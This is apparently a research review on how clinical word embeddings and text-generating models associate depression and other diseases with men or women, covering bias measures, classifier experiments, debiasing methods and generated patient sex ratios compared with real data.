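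Gordon and Van Durme propose that the more expected a fact is, the less likely anyone is to state it. Writers mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. The same habit would lead them to write "male breast cancer" far more often per case than "female breast cancer". They also leave out facts that follow from other facts, so an article on prostate cancer can refer to "patients" throughout without mentioning men.

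How much this matters depends on the sex ratio. With 140 women per man, as in the US breast cancer forecasts, writers would have to state the patient's sex 140 times as often in male cases as in female cases for men and women to be mentioned equally. For depression, 1.56 times as often would be enough, so a slight habit of remarking on depressed men could hide the real difference. But depression in a man is much less surprising than breast cancer in a man, so the habit should be weaker.

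Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary by genre, and it probably affects hospital notes less than abstracts. A nurse writing in English has to choose "he" or "she" whether or not the patient's sex is surprising, but can leave out a disease. A note about heart surgery may not mention a long history of depression, and if staff left it out more often for women than for men, the ratio of female to male mentions would fall. Gordon and Van Durme didn't look at diseases or medical text, so this is a guess.

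### Male words as the default for people

A disease term might also lean male just because it occurs in text about people. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, tested whether words such as "person", "somebody" and "humanity" are closer to male or female words. In a fastText embedding trained on 630 billion words from the web, the average cosine similarity of the 30 words for people was 0.017 higher with male words than with female words, a medium-sized effect of 0.465 standard deviations. Words for personality traits and for things people do were also closer to male words, though by less.

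They repeated the analysis with BioWordVec and found virtually the same male default. They also ruled out two obvious causes in the web embedding. Male words were not significantly more frequent than female words, and the result held after they removed words such as "he" that writers sometimes use for a person of either sex.

Medical text often mentions people without stating their sex, as in "the patient" or "subjects". If those contexts are slightly closer to male words, the diseases mentioned in them could be too. Bailey and colleagues found a difference in average cosines of 0.017. The corresponding signed cosine would be larger if the distance between the average female and male words is less than 1, which is likely. Since "depression" scores only −0.01 in BioWordVec, this male lean alone could put it on the male side. However, Bailey and colleagues didn't test disease names.

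In their study, male words were about equally close to traits that people consider typical of men and of women, while female words were closer to the traits considered typical of women. If diseases follow this pattern, a disease may lean male only because it has no particular link with women, rather than because it is linked with men.

The published scores are evidence against the male default as the main cause. It should push every disease towards men, but the other four disorders that Sogancioglu and colleagues scored all lean female in both medical embeddings, even antisocial personality disorder, which is more common in men. The shortage of women in MIMIC-III is a weak explanation for the same reason. Something specific to the term "depression" seems to move it to the male side.

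### The other meanings of "depression"

One specific possible cause is that a word can have several senses. A static embedding gives "depression" one vector, whether it means the mood disorder, ST depression (a dip in a heart tracing that can signal poor blood supply to the heart), or respiratory depression (the slowed breathing that opioids and sedatives can cause). If the other two uses occur mostly in notes about men, the vector could lean male even though the mood disorder is mostly mentioned in notes about women.

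The earlier calculation shows how many such uses it would take. Start with 100 mentions of the mood disorder in men and 157 in women, which is what a 2:1 rate gives when 44% of patients are female. Add $x$ mentions in another sense, of which a share $p$ concern men. On a plain count of mentions, the two sexes are level when

$$157+(1-p)x=100+px,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{57}{2p-1}$$

A measure that allows for the mix of patients has a different zero point, because its score is neutral when women have 44% of the mentions. The lean then reverses beyond

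$$x=\frac{44}{p-0.56}$$

| Share of other-sense mentions that concern men | Mentions needed, plain count | Mentions needed, allowing for patient mix |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57 (18% of all uses) | 100 (28%) |
| 75% | 114 (31%) | 232 (47%) |
| 58.7%, as for heart disease in MIMIC-III | 328 (56%) | 1,630 (86%) |
| 56%, as for all patients | 476 (65%) | Never |

The third row is the most realistic for heart tracings, since men were 58.7% of the MIMIC-III patients whose discharge notes mentioned heart disease. For "depression" to lean male in that row, ST depression would have to make up more than half of all uses of the word on a plain count, or 86% after allowing for the mix of patients. At the GBD ratio of 1.56 the thresholds are lower, but the pattern is the same.

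The only available count of senses comes from research abstracts. For a test collection, eleven annotators judged the meaning of 50 ambiguous terms, using 100 instances of each from records added to the MEDLINE database in 1998. They could choose "none" when no listed meaning fitted, according to *Disambiguation of biomedical text using diverse sources of information* (Stevenson, Guo and colleagues, 2008). *A Learning-Based Approach for Biomedical Word Sense Disambiguation* (Al-Mubaid and Gungu, 2012) reports that for "depression" they chose the mental disorder 85 times and "none" 15 times. Even if all 15 of those "none" uses concerned men, they would be too few to reverse a 2:1 female-to-male rate. With only 100 instances, the true share of "none" uses could be anywhere from about 9% to 23%.

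The share is probably higher in intensive-care notes, which include reports on heart tracings. Parthipan and colleagues found the problem serious enough in notes from Stanford's hospitals to write rules removing sentences about heart tracings and orthopaedic conditions, but they don't report how many the rules removed.

Counting mentions also misses an indirect way for a word to pick up a gender lean. A report on a heart tracing may contain no pronouns, so it adds nothing to either the male or the female count. But "depression" would still appear near the same words as other heart terms, and if those terms lean male, training could make "depression" lean male too.

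The embedding studies give some reasons to doubt that word sense is the whole cause. Sogancioglu and colleagues gave Clinical-BERT a sentence stating that depression is a mental health disorder, so the model should favour the right sense, yet "depression" still has a strong male lean of −0.11. In BioWordVec, which can't separate the senses, the word barely leans at all. Sogancioglu and Kaya found a male lean in both embeddings for a list that includes "anxiety" and "falling asleep", which have nothing to do with heart tracings. But some words on the list are ambiguous too, such as "depressed", which doctors also use to describe a weakly pumping heart.

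Neither study tested this explanation directly. A researcher could do so by labelling each use of "depression" in MIMIC-III with its sense, replacing the word with separate tokens for mood, heart tracing and breathing, and retraining a static embedding. If word sense is the cause, the mood token should lean female and at least one of the others male. If the mood token still leans male, something else is the cause. The researcher would also need a control that splits the same number of uses at random, because rarer tokens get less reliable vectors. With Clinical-BERT, the researcher could skip retraining and compare the vector of "depression" in real sentences about antidepressants with its vector in real sentences about heart tracings.

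A study by Parthipan and colleagues suggests what such a test might find. After filtering out other senses of "depression" and adding diagnosis codes and drug records, they identified 4,306 surgical patients with depression, of whom 3,142 (73%) were women. The study covers a different hospital and a different kind of patient, and without the sex of all the surgical patients, we can't compare rates of depression between women and men. But it does show that the patients with depression in hospital records can be mostly women.

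### What the measures correct for

Each measure removes only distortions that affect the term and the measure's point of comparison equally. RIPA and the signed cosine compare "she" with "he", so they largely remove the effect of a difference in how often the two words occur. They don't remove the male default, which Bailey and colleagues found even where male and female words were about equally frequent.

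The log-probability score subtracts the model's default, which cancels most of any general preference for "he" in sentences about patients. WEAT cancels any gender lean that its two lists of diseases share. Bailey and colleagues point out that WEAT's double subtraction also hides an asymmetry they found, in which female words were closer to traits considered typical of women, but male words were not closer to traits considered typical of men.

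| Distortion | Signed cosine or RIPA | Log-probability score | WEAT between two disease lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer women among the patients | Mostly corrected | Mostly corrected | Corrected |
| Male words as the default | Not corrected | Mostly corrected | Corrected |
| One sex tested less for a disease | Not corrected | Not corrected | Not corrected |
| Writers state the unexpected sex | Not corrected | Not corrected | Not corrected |
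| Several senses of one word | Not corrected | Partly, if the sentence makes the sense clear | Not corrected |

The entries for the signed cosine and RIPA assume that vectors reproduce the statistics of the text, but trained vectors do so only roughly. The log-probability correction can also fall short. In Zhang and colleagues' results, almost every topic, even hypertension, leaned male after training on hospital notes.

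No calculation on the vectors can correct the distortions in the third and fourth rows, because a woman whose heart disease nobody tested for looks the same in the text as a woman with a healthy heart. A correction would need outside information, such as testing rates by sex or a survey that examined everyone.

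## Does an accurate or conflicting association change clinical predictions?

The direction of a gender association can carry over into clinical predictions, so a conflicting association can make a program miss more cases in one sex. Sogancioglu and colleagues, who introduced the terms "accurate" and "conflicting" in 2021, also claimed that accurate biases help later predictions, but nobody has shown this yet. The usual test of gender bias in classifiers can't show it, because it counts any use of the patient's gender as an error.

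### Changing only the pronouns

Sogancioglu and Kaya tested how their four embeddings affect classifiers that detect depression in hospital notes. They trained the classifiers on 360 of the 672 MIMIC-III notes that two experts had labelled "depression" or "none", using 90 notes of each label for each gender. They then copied the remaining 312 notes and swapped the gender words in the copies, so the two versions of each note differed only in words such as "he" and "she".

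Classifiers trained on the unaltered notes classified the two versions differently in 10 to 30 of the 312 pairs, or 3% to 10%. In some of these pairs, the predicted probabilities differed only slightly. In one example from the 2023 follow-up study, the probability of depression was 0.51 with female pronouns and 0.48 with male ones, on either side of the cut-off.

To find out how much of this comes from the embedding, Sogancioglu and Kaya also trained classifiers on notes without gender words, so that any remaining difference should come from the word vectors. The arithmetic is simple if the program represents a note as the average of its word vectors, as in the follow-up study. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a note of $n$ words, changing $k$ instances of "he" to "she" changes the score by

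$$\Delta=\frac{k}{n}\;w\cdot(v_{\text{she}}-v_{\text{he}})$$

The model's weights point towards words typical of notes about depressed patients. If the embedding associates those words with women, the dot product of the weights and the vector for "she" is positive, so each "she" in a note makes the model more likely to predict depression.

The table shows the results for three kinds of classifier trained without gender words. Each ratio is the lower rate of missed depression divided by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates. The word after each ratio gives the version of the notes in which the classifier missed fewer cases.

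| Embedding | Direct Bias | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioWordVec | 0.09, male | 0.72, male | 0.79, male | 1.00 |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04, male | 0.62, male | 0.92, male | 0.92, male |
| Word2vec, Google News | 0.04, female | 0.36, female | 0.88, female | 0.37, female |
| BERT, Wikipedia and books | 0.02, female | 0.76, female | 1.00 | 0.87, female |

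In ten of the twelve comparisons, the classifier missed fewer cases in the gender that the embedding associates with depression, and the other two showed no difference. This is fairly good evidence that the direction of an embedding's association affects which gender's cases the classifier misses more often, but there are only four embeddings. If each had an even chance of matching, all four would match one time in 16.

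The conflicting association in the clinical embeddings disadvantages women. A support vector machine using BioWordVec missed depression about 1.4 times as often in the female version of the notes as in the male version. The accurate association in the Google News embedding produced a larger gap, this time against men. A support vector machine using that embedding missed depression 2.8 times as often in the male version.

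A higher bias score did not mean a larger effect. BioWordVec has the highest Direct Bias, but the Google News embedding has the largest gaps, with less than half as much Direct Bias. Based on the formula, this may be because the effect depends on the words that distinguish depressed patients in these particular notes, whereas Direct Bias is calculated from a fixed list of synonyms. Sogancioglu and Kaya also mention that the list may not suit the notes.

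This experiment can't show whether an accurate association helps. Every note appears once with each gender, so the pronouns carry no information about the right answer, and using them can only make a classifier less accurate. The two clinical embeddings did slightly better than the general ones with a support vector machine, despite leaning toward conflicting associations, but they were also trained on far more medical text, so overall performance doesn't answer the question either.

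Training on the original notes and the swapped copies together largely solved the problem, raising the ratio to 0.90 or more for every embedding and classifier with little change in overall performance.

### When the training notes are unbalanced

Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah repeated the experiment in 2023 for depression, alcohol abuse, substance abuse and other psychiatric disorders. For alcohol abuse, they had too few notes about women to balance the training set, so the positive examples came from 50 men and 10 women.

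This imbalance affected predictions more than the embedding did, so a developer who checked only the embedding would have missed most of the problem. With all four embeddings, classifiers trained on the unaltered notes detected alcohol abuse more often when the note said "he", and their predictions differed within 7% to 14% of pairs. The rate was highest with the general BERT model, at 30 of 210 pairs. Swapping the gender words in the training notes made all four classifiers detect alcohol abuse more often when the note said "she". Removing the gender words reduced the rate to between 1% and 3%.

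Alcohol abuse is more common in men, so at least the direction of the imbalance is correct. Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah still consider the result harmful. They conclude that even accurate differences in prevalence in the training data might harm a model, because it then treats identical notes differently. This conclusion is in tension with the 2021 claim, by the same lead author, that accurate biases help.

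For depression, where the training set was balanced, removing the gender words raised the share of changed answers from 4% to 25% with the Google News embedding, and the share also rose with the other three. This is probably because a classifier learns to ignore "he" and "she" when they appear equally often in both kinds of training note, but can't learn to ignore them when they never appear. Removing pronouns from the training notes but leaving them in new notes is therefore a poor safeguard.

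### Does a larger score mean a larger effect?

Research outside medicine has also found no reliable link between the size of a bias score and its effect. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained hundreds of models to look for such a link in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They deliberately made word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased, measured each embedding with WEAT, and used it in a practical task. The tasks included working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech in English or Spanish. The WEAT score had a moderately high correlation with the performance gap between groups in a handful of conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

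This is partly because the two measurements often concern different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a re-analysis in which WEAT used words taken from the task itself. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) tested a bias measure that had correlated strongly with task bias when both were measured on the same dataset. When computed on a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in task bias. For depression, this suggests scoring the words that occur in the notes instead of a general list of synonyms.

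Results for newer language models are mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds that biases can carry over from a model to its tasks when the same metric measures both. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews evidence for and against this link, and notes that the stronger links tend to come from studies of prompted models and of tasks such as summarising text.

The most recent test, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), found almost no link between models' associations and their decisions. It asked eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, about Chilean surnames. When the models divided 100 points between levels of social status for each surname, they gave high status 6 to 62 more points for surnames typical of the elite than for common ones. The models then scored applicants for university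 places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with identical records under different surnames. The surname's effect on scores was reliably close to zero for five models, and none of the eight showed a large advantage for elite surnames.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and effect was 0.201, but with so few models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 is compatible with that result. A finer comparison of 80 combinations of surnames and models gave 0.065, which is stronger evidence against a close link. Medicine could still be different, because a patient's sex is evidence about some diseases, whereas a surname is no evidence of an applicant's merit and there is good reason for a model to disregard it.

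### Gaps between real patients

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of predictions by applying a BERT model they had trained on MIMIC-III notes to 57 tasks. One task was predicting death in hospital. The other 56 were detecting each of 28 diseases or groups of diseases, once from all of a patient's notes and once from a single early note. The classifiers also received the patient's age and illness severity scores.

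The most important measure here is recall, the share of ill patients whom the classifier finds. Recall differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks, compared with about three expected by chance, and it was better for men in 8 of the 13. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as favouring the majority group, but if each difference were equally likely to favour either sex, men would have better recall in at least 8 of 13 tasks about 29% of the time. The pattern is clearer for false alarms, whose rate differed significantly in 20 tasks and was higher for women in 16 of them.

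These gaps can't be traced to gender associations because they come from comparing different patients, not two versions of the same note. Zhang and colleagues suggest that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make any single disease harder to detect. None of the 57 tasks is specifically about a mental disorder, so the gaps also don't show whether the male lean for depression affects predictions.

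### How much should a patient's sex count?

Bayes' rule shows how far a program should change its estimate when it learns a patient's sex. Suppose that a note without any gender words gives a 50% probability of some disease, or odds of 1. Learning the patient's sex changes the odds as follows:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{sex}\mid\text{disease})}{P(\text{sex}\mid\text{no disease})}$$

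Suppose half the population is female, and let $R$ be the female-to-male ratio among people with a disease. Women then make up $R/(R+1)$ of the people with the disease and, if it is rare, about half of everyone else. Knowing that a patient is a woman should therefore multiply the odds of disease by $2R/(R+1)$, and knowing that the patient is a man should multiply them by $2/(R+1)$. This assumes that the rest of the note is equally strong evidence in both sexes.

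The ratio is roughly 100:1 for breast cancer and, by some estimates, close to 2:1 for depression.

| How the program uses sex | Woman, 100:1 | Man, 100:1 | Woman, 2:1 | Man, 2:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 66% | 2% | 57% | 40% |
| Not at all | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| In reverse | 2% | 66% | 40% | 57% |

The last row shows a conflicting association of the same strength. At 2:1, even a reversed association is off by only 17 percentage points. At 100:1, learning that the patient is a woman adds 16 points, while learning that the patient is a man removes 48.

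Suppose a man has breast cancer and his note describes a suspicious lump. If the program flags every patient with a probability of at least 10%, it would flag him when it ignores sex but miss him when it uses sex correctly. However, ignoring sex would also flag about 50 men without cancer for every man who has it.

There are better ways to find him. If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the program should flag anyone whose probability of cancer is above 1%, which includes him at 2%. Stronger evidence, such as a biopsy report, would also help. If the report made the probability 99.9% before the program considered sex, the probability for a man would still be 95% afterward.

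An accurate association in an embedding does not guarantee any of this, because its strength may not match the sex ratio. If it is too strong, it could push the man's probability far below 2%, and even a sensible cut-off would then miss him.

### Requiring the same answer

Sogancioglu, Kaya and Salah define a fair classifier as one that treats two notes alike if they differ only in gender pronouns, a criterion called counterfactual token fairness. This is a natural requirement for someone who worries that a woman's depression goes unnoticed because her note says "she".

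The demand is incompatible with keeping accurate associations. Dividing the multiplier for a woman by the multiplier for a man gives

$$\frac{2R/(R+1)}{2/(R+1)}=R$$

The correct odds for the male and female versions of a note differ by a factor equal to the disease's sex ratio, so they match only if the disease is equally common in both sexes. For breast cancer, they should differ a hundredfold. A classifier that gives both versions the same answer has to cancel the effect of every accurate association in its embedding along with the conflicting ones.

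How much accuracy is lost by requiring equal predictions for men and women depends on the task. In the 2023 study, annotators marked a note for depression if it recorded a diagnosis, a prescription for antidepressants or an attempt at self-harm. When the note already contains the answer, the patient's sex barely changes the prediction. If depression is twice as common in women, a probability of 99.9% becomes 99.92% for a woman and 99.85% for a man. Requiring equal predictions is therefore sensible for this kind of reading task. Accuracy suffers when a program predicts a disease that nobody has recorded yet. Even then, equal predictions might be safer if the sex ratio is in dispute, as it is for depression, because using a wrong ratio would repeat doctors' mistakes.

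Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, train medical language models to give equivalent answers whatever the patient's gender or race. A "teacher" model first answers a question that mentions neither. The model in training then gives two answers to a version that does, and is trained to prefer the one closer in meaning to the teacher's. Poulain and colleagues concede that someone must first check that no question has a justified difference between groups, as one about complications of pregnancy would. Their method therefore still relies on someone deciding where sex matters, which the terms "accurate" and "conflicting" were meant to identify.

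### Taking gender information out

Another approach is to remove gender information before the classifier can use it. While training their clinical BERT, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network to predict the patient's gender from the embedding, and trained the main model to make that prediction fail. The number of significant gaps in recall fell from 13 to 9, but the number in false alarms stayed at 20, and a new classifier could still recover the gender information afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also doubt whether the aim is right, because full success would mean predicting each disease equally often in men and women, whatever the real rates.

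Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*, removed words from the notes instead. They ranked every word by how much its frequency differed between notes about men and notes about women, then deleted words from the top of the list. They measured the effect with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance.

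Minot and colleagues removed 20 pronouns and other obviously gendered words from about 1,300 notes, and a BERT classifier's score for guessing the patient's gender fell from 0.94 to about zero. With ten rounds of training instead of one, the score rose back to 0.88, so the remaining words evidently still contained plenty of clues to gender.

The ranked list worked better. In MIMIC-III, deleting its top 268 words cut the score for predicting gender from above 0.9 to about 0.2. For six of the ten most common conditions, performance did not drop much until the deleted words accounted for about 80% of the measured difference between men's and women's notes. At a setting of 70%, the scores for most conditions had fallen by between 5% and 40%.

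The exception was urinary tract infection, where the classifier lost all its predictive power. It is the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients, and by the paper's counts the rate in women is about twice that in men. Deleting an accurate association might have caused the loss, but the evidence is weak because the score was only 0.23 to begin with. Across 123 conditions, Minot and colleagues found little relation between the loss of accuracy and the share of women among the patients.

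Such a method also deletes clinical information. Removing "husband", which ranks fourth on the list, matters little, but "hypothyroidism" ranks twelfth. Deleting that word removes a diagnosis from the note because the disease is more common in women.

### Keeping it in

In *Gender-sensitive word embeddings for healthcare*, Agmon, Gillis and colleagues (2022) argue that a program should use gender because it affects which diseases people get and how symptoms appear. They see the problem as too little knowledge about women. In their data, for example, women were 51% of patients with liver cirrhosis but 30% of participants in trials that mention the disease.

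They therefore trained a word2vec embedding on 16,772 clinical trial abstracts and gave more weight to trials with more women. An abstract appeared 20 times in the training text if the trial had over 100 women, 10 times if it had 11 to 100, once if it had 1 to 10, and not at all if it had none. The comparison embedding used every abstract once.

The weighted embedding did better at predicting which pairs of diseases tend to occur together in women, how long a hospital stay would last, and whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within 30 days. The first task used records from an Israeli health provider. Scores for the first and third tasks are areas under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

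| Task | Measure | Women, ordinary | Women, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases that occur together | Area under the curve | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Length of stay | Average error in days | 4.66 | 4.59 |
| Return to intensive care | Area under the curve | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Predictions for men also improved, with the average error for length of stay falling from 4.64 to 4.60 days. But the weighting favours large trials as well as trials with women, and it makes the training text much longer. Either effect could improve the vectors for everyone. A fairer comparison would repeat abstracts equally often, regardless of the participants' sex.

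Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, report that this weighting did not work well for BERT. They developed a different method, TeDi-BERT, that relies on trials including more women over time. While a small BERT model learns from trial abstracts, a second network is trained to tell old abstracts (2010 to 2013) from new ones (2016 to 2018), and the BERT model learns to make them indistinguishable. This should bring the model's representations of older findings closer to those of newer ones.

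Compared with an ordinary BERT model trained on the same kind of abstracts, TeDi-BERT raised the area under the curve for readmission from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men. The error in predicted length of stay fell by 0.06 days, or about an hour and a half, for both sexes. These gains are small, and the gap between the sexes stayed the same in these rounded figures.

The same study includes the most direct comparison with removing gender information. Agmon, Singer and Radinsky took the ordinary medical model and repeatedly removed the directions that separate feminine from masculine words. It then performed worse on both tasks, and for length of stay it did worse than a BERT model with no medical training. They conclude that gender information has clinical value and that removing it is a mistake.

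The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The vectors had only 128 dimensions, and 35 rounds of removal could delete up to 35 of them, more than a quarter of the space. The researchers acknowledge that this may have damaged other aspects of meaning. Comparing the loss with that from removing 35 random directions would show how much of it was related to gender.

Neither study by Agmon's group tests whether an accurate association improves predictions. The models that predicted length of stay and readmission received demographic details separately from the embeddings, and in the 2022 study these details included the patient's gender. The models could therefore learn from the hospital data how much gender matters, whatever the disease vectors contained.

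## Do text-generating models reproduce real sex ratios?

Text-generating models rarely reproduce real sex ratios. When asked to write about patients with a given disease, they tend to exaggerate moderate sex differences, and if the disease affects both sexes equally, most of the patients they describe are men. For depression, some models describe mostly women and others mostly men.

Text-generating models are easier to check than embeddings because a researcher can count the patients they describe. If a model writes 1,000 cases of multiple sclerosis and 750 are about women, its female-to-male ratio is 3, and the researcher can compare that directly with the real ratio. A cosine of 0.1 between embeddings doesn't correspond to any clinical figure. With 1,000 cases, chance would rarely move the share of women by more than about three percentage points.

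Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases for each of 18 diseases and compared the patients' demographics with US figures. Of the multiple sclerosis patients whose gender the model stated, 96% were women, or 22 women per man, compared with a real ratio of about 3 to 1. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which are about equally common in men and women, GPT-4 was much more likely to write about men.

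GPT-4's association of multiple sclerosis with women is accurate, but the sex ratio it produces is about seven times too high. The terms "accurate" and "conflicting" describe only the direction of an association, so they don't show whether a model exaggerates the real difference, as GPT-4 did here, or understates it.

### French clinical cases

In *Women do not have heart attacks!*, Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and BLOOM. They first trained each model further on 2,048 real clinical cases in French. The patient was a woman in 48% of these cases, so the extra training shouldn't have pushed the models far towards either gender.

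Each prompt gave a patient's age and a list of symptoms and procedures from a real case of one of ten disorders. A third of the prompts specified a woman, a third a man, and a third no gender. The models wrote 21,000 cases, 700 for each combination of disorder and gender prompt. A patient's gender is easy to identify in French because even the word for "patient" has masculine and feminine forms. Software classified the patients by counting these gendered forms, and it was right in 343 of the 350 cases a researcher checked.

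The table shows the results for prompts that don't specify a gender. The real figures come from a French hospital's records or, where it had too few patients, from published estimates. The generated shares are calculated from the ratios that Ducel and colleagues report.

| Disorder | Women, real | Women, generated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | 100% | 87% | Understated |
| Breast cancer | 99.3% | 89% | Understated |
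| Osteoporosis | 70% | Under 50% | Conflicting |
| Depression | 66% | 36% | Conflicting |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 53.1% | 13% | Conflicting |
| Colon cancer | 49.5% | 24% | Exaggerated |
| Heart attack | 40% | 11% | Exaggerated |
| COVID-19 | 37.8% | 21% | Exaggerated |
| Bladder cancer | 19.8% | 17% | About right |
| Prostate cancer | 0% | 11% | Understated |

The models attributed depression to men 1.8 times as often as to women, although twice as many women as men actually have it. For heart attack, they generated about 8.1 men per woman, while the real ratio is 1.5.

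The breast cancer result looks accurate as a percentage but not as a ratio. The generated share of women is only ten percentage points too low, which Ducel and colleagues describe as relatively close to the real share. But the models produced about 8 women per man, while the real figures imply 142. Among 700 cases, that means about 76 men instead of five. Classification errors can't explain the difference, since an error rate of 2% would add only about 14 men.

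The generated text overstated the share of men for every disorder except prostate cancer. The male default that Bailey and colleagues found in web text may contribute, but the excess ranges from 3 percentage points for bladder cancer to 40 for sickle-cell anaemia. Some of this variation could come from the prompts, because a list of symptoms from a real patient can hint at that patient's gender.

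When the prompt specified a gender, about 12% of the cases didn't match it. For breast cancer, 24% didn't match, and the vast majority of these mismatches came from prompts that asked for a man. Since only half of the breast cancer prompts asked for a man, probably more than 40% of those requests failed.

### Synthetic health records

*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test with prompts that named the disease. Seven open models from three families each wrote 1,000 patient records for each of 20 diseases, or 140,000 in all. The researchers compared the records with published US figures.

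For depression, the result depends heavily on the model. In reality, 63.3% of people with depression are women, or about 1.7 women for every man. The table leaves out records that don't state the patient's sex. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Women | Women per man | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 74% | 2.8 | Exaggerated |
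| Qwen-7B | 89% | 8.1 | Exaggerated |
| Qwen-14B | 99% | 164 | Exaggerated |
| Llama 2-7B | 50% | 1.0 | No lean |
| Llama 2-13B | 91% | 10.5 | Exaggerated |
| Yi-6B | 65% | 1.9 | About right |
| Yi-34B | 46% | 0.8 | Conflicting |

Huang and colleagues list depression among the diseases for which larger models favour women, but the largest model, Yi-34B, gave men a small majority. Qwen-14B and Yi-6B would both count as accurate if we checked only which sex was more common, although Qwen-14B has 164 women per man and Yi-6B has 1.9.

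For most other diseases, the largest model in each family wrote almost exclusively about one sex. Women are 48% of Americans with hypertension, but they were only 2% to 5% of these models' hypertension patients. Huntington's disease affects both sexes equally, but 75% to 91% of the generated patients were men. The models generated mostly men for every disease with 50% women or fewer and mostly women for those with at least 74%, so the switch from men to women evidently happens somewhere above 50%. Depression, at 63%, falls in between, which may be why its results differ between models.

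Huang and colleagues measure bias by subtracting the real share of a sex from its generated share, which can hide large errors when some records give no sex. Of the 1,000 HIV records that Llama 2-13B generated, 78.9% were about men, only three records were about women, and a fifth gave no sex. Men make up 81.1% of real HIV patients, so the measured bias for men is only 2.2 percentage points. Yet the model generated 263 men per woman, when the real ratio is about 4.

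They conclude that larger models are more biased, though they concede the trend wasn't statistically significant. The smallest model may look less biased partly because it was bad at the task, with only 63% of its records complete.

Other studies found male majorities too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and reports that men made up 79.2% of one model's hypertension patients, which conflicts with the 42.4% in national data. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, men made up 65% of the patients from GPT-3.5 and 93% of those from a GPT-4 model, compared with 49% of the UK population.

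A model can also give the wrong number of ill people for both sexes. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) had four models simulate answers to a depression questionnaire. The scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group with US survey data. A sex ratio can't reveal this error because it only compares women with men.

### Why the ratios become extreme

One likely reason is that models treat a request for a case as a request for a typical one. Most people with multiple sclerosis are women, so the typical patient is a woman, and a model that describes a typical patient 1,000 times will describe a woman nearly every time. No single case is wrong, but the full set overstates the proportion of patients who are women.

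The way models choose words can add to the exaggeration. A text-generating model gives each possible next word a probability and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. Suppose that the patient's sex depends on a single word, and that the model makes "female" $r$ times as probable as "male". At temperature $T$, the ratio among the generated patients is

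$$r_T=r^{1/T}$$

Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which would exaggerate sex ratios even if GPT-4 had learned them exactly. For multiple sclerosis, the real ratio of 3.1 would become $3.1^{1/0.7}$, or about 5. The observed ratio was 22, so temperature explains only part of the error. Zack and colleagues also found that changing the temperature made little difference.

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same 18 diseases with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The share of women was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10 diseases with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1, the same number as with GPT-4. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned that a disease was more common in some group but gave no percentages. This fits the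 typical-case explanation, since a model can pick a typical patient based only on which group is larger but needs the percentages to produce a realistic mix.

In cardiology, the newer GPT-4o reproduced real sex ratios somewhat better than GPT-4. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (Krieger, Hameed and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4's cases included too many men for 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o's cases included too many men for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and too many women for the other four. Even so, 93% of GPT-4o's heart attack patients were men, compared with about 61% of real patients.

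Simple instructions didn't correct GPT-4's sex ratios. When Zack and colleagues asked it to consider how common each disease is in different groups, the results barely changed. It overrepresented women for every disease when they asked it to avoid bias.

### Guessing the sex from the symptoms

Another way to test a model is to describe a patient without stating the sex and ask for a guess. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* did this with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Clinicians wrote 50 cases in which sex shouldn't affect the initial diagnosis, and each model had to answer "male" or "female" ten times per case. All four models answered "female" every time in psychiatry and "male" every time in cardiology. (The paper's discussion contradicts its results by saying that the models often labelled cardiology female.)

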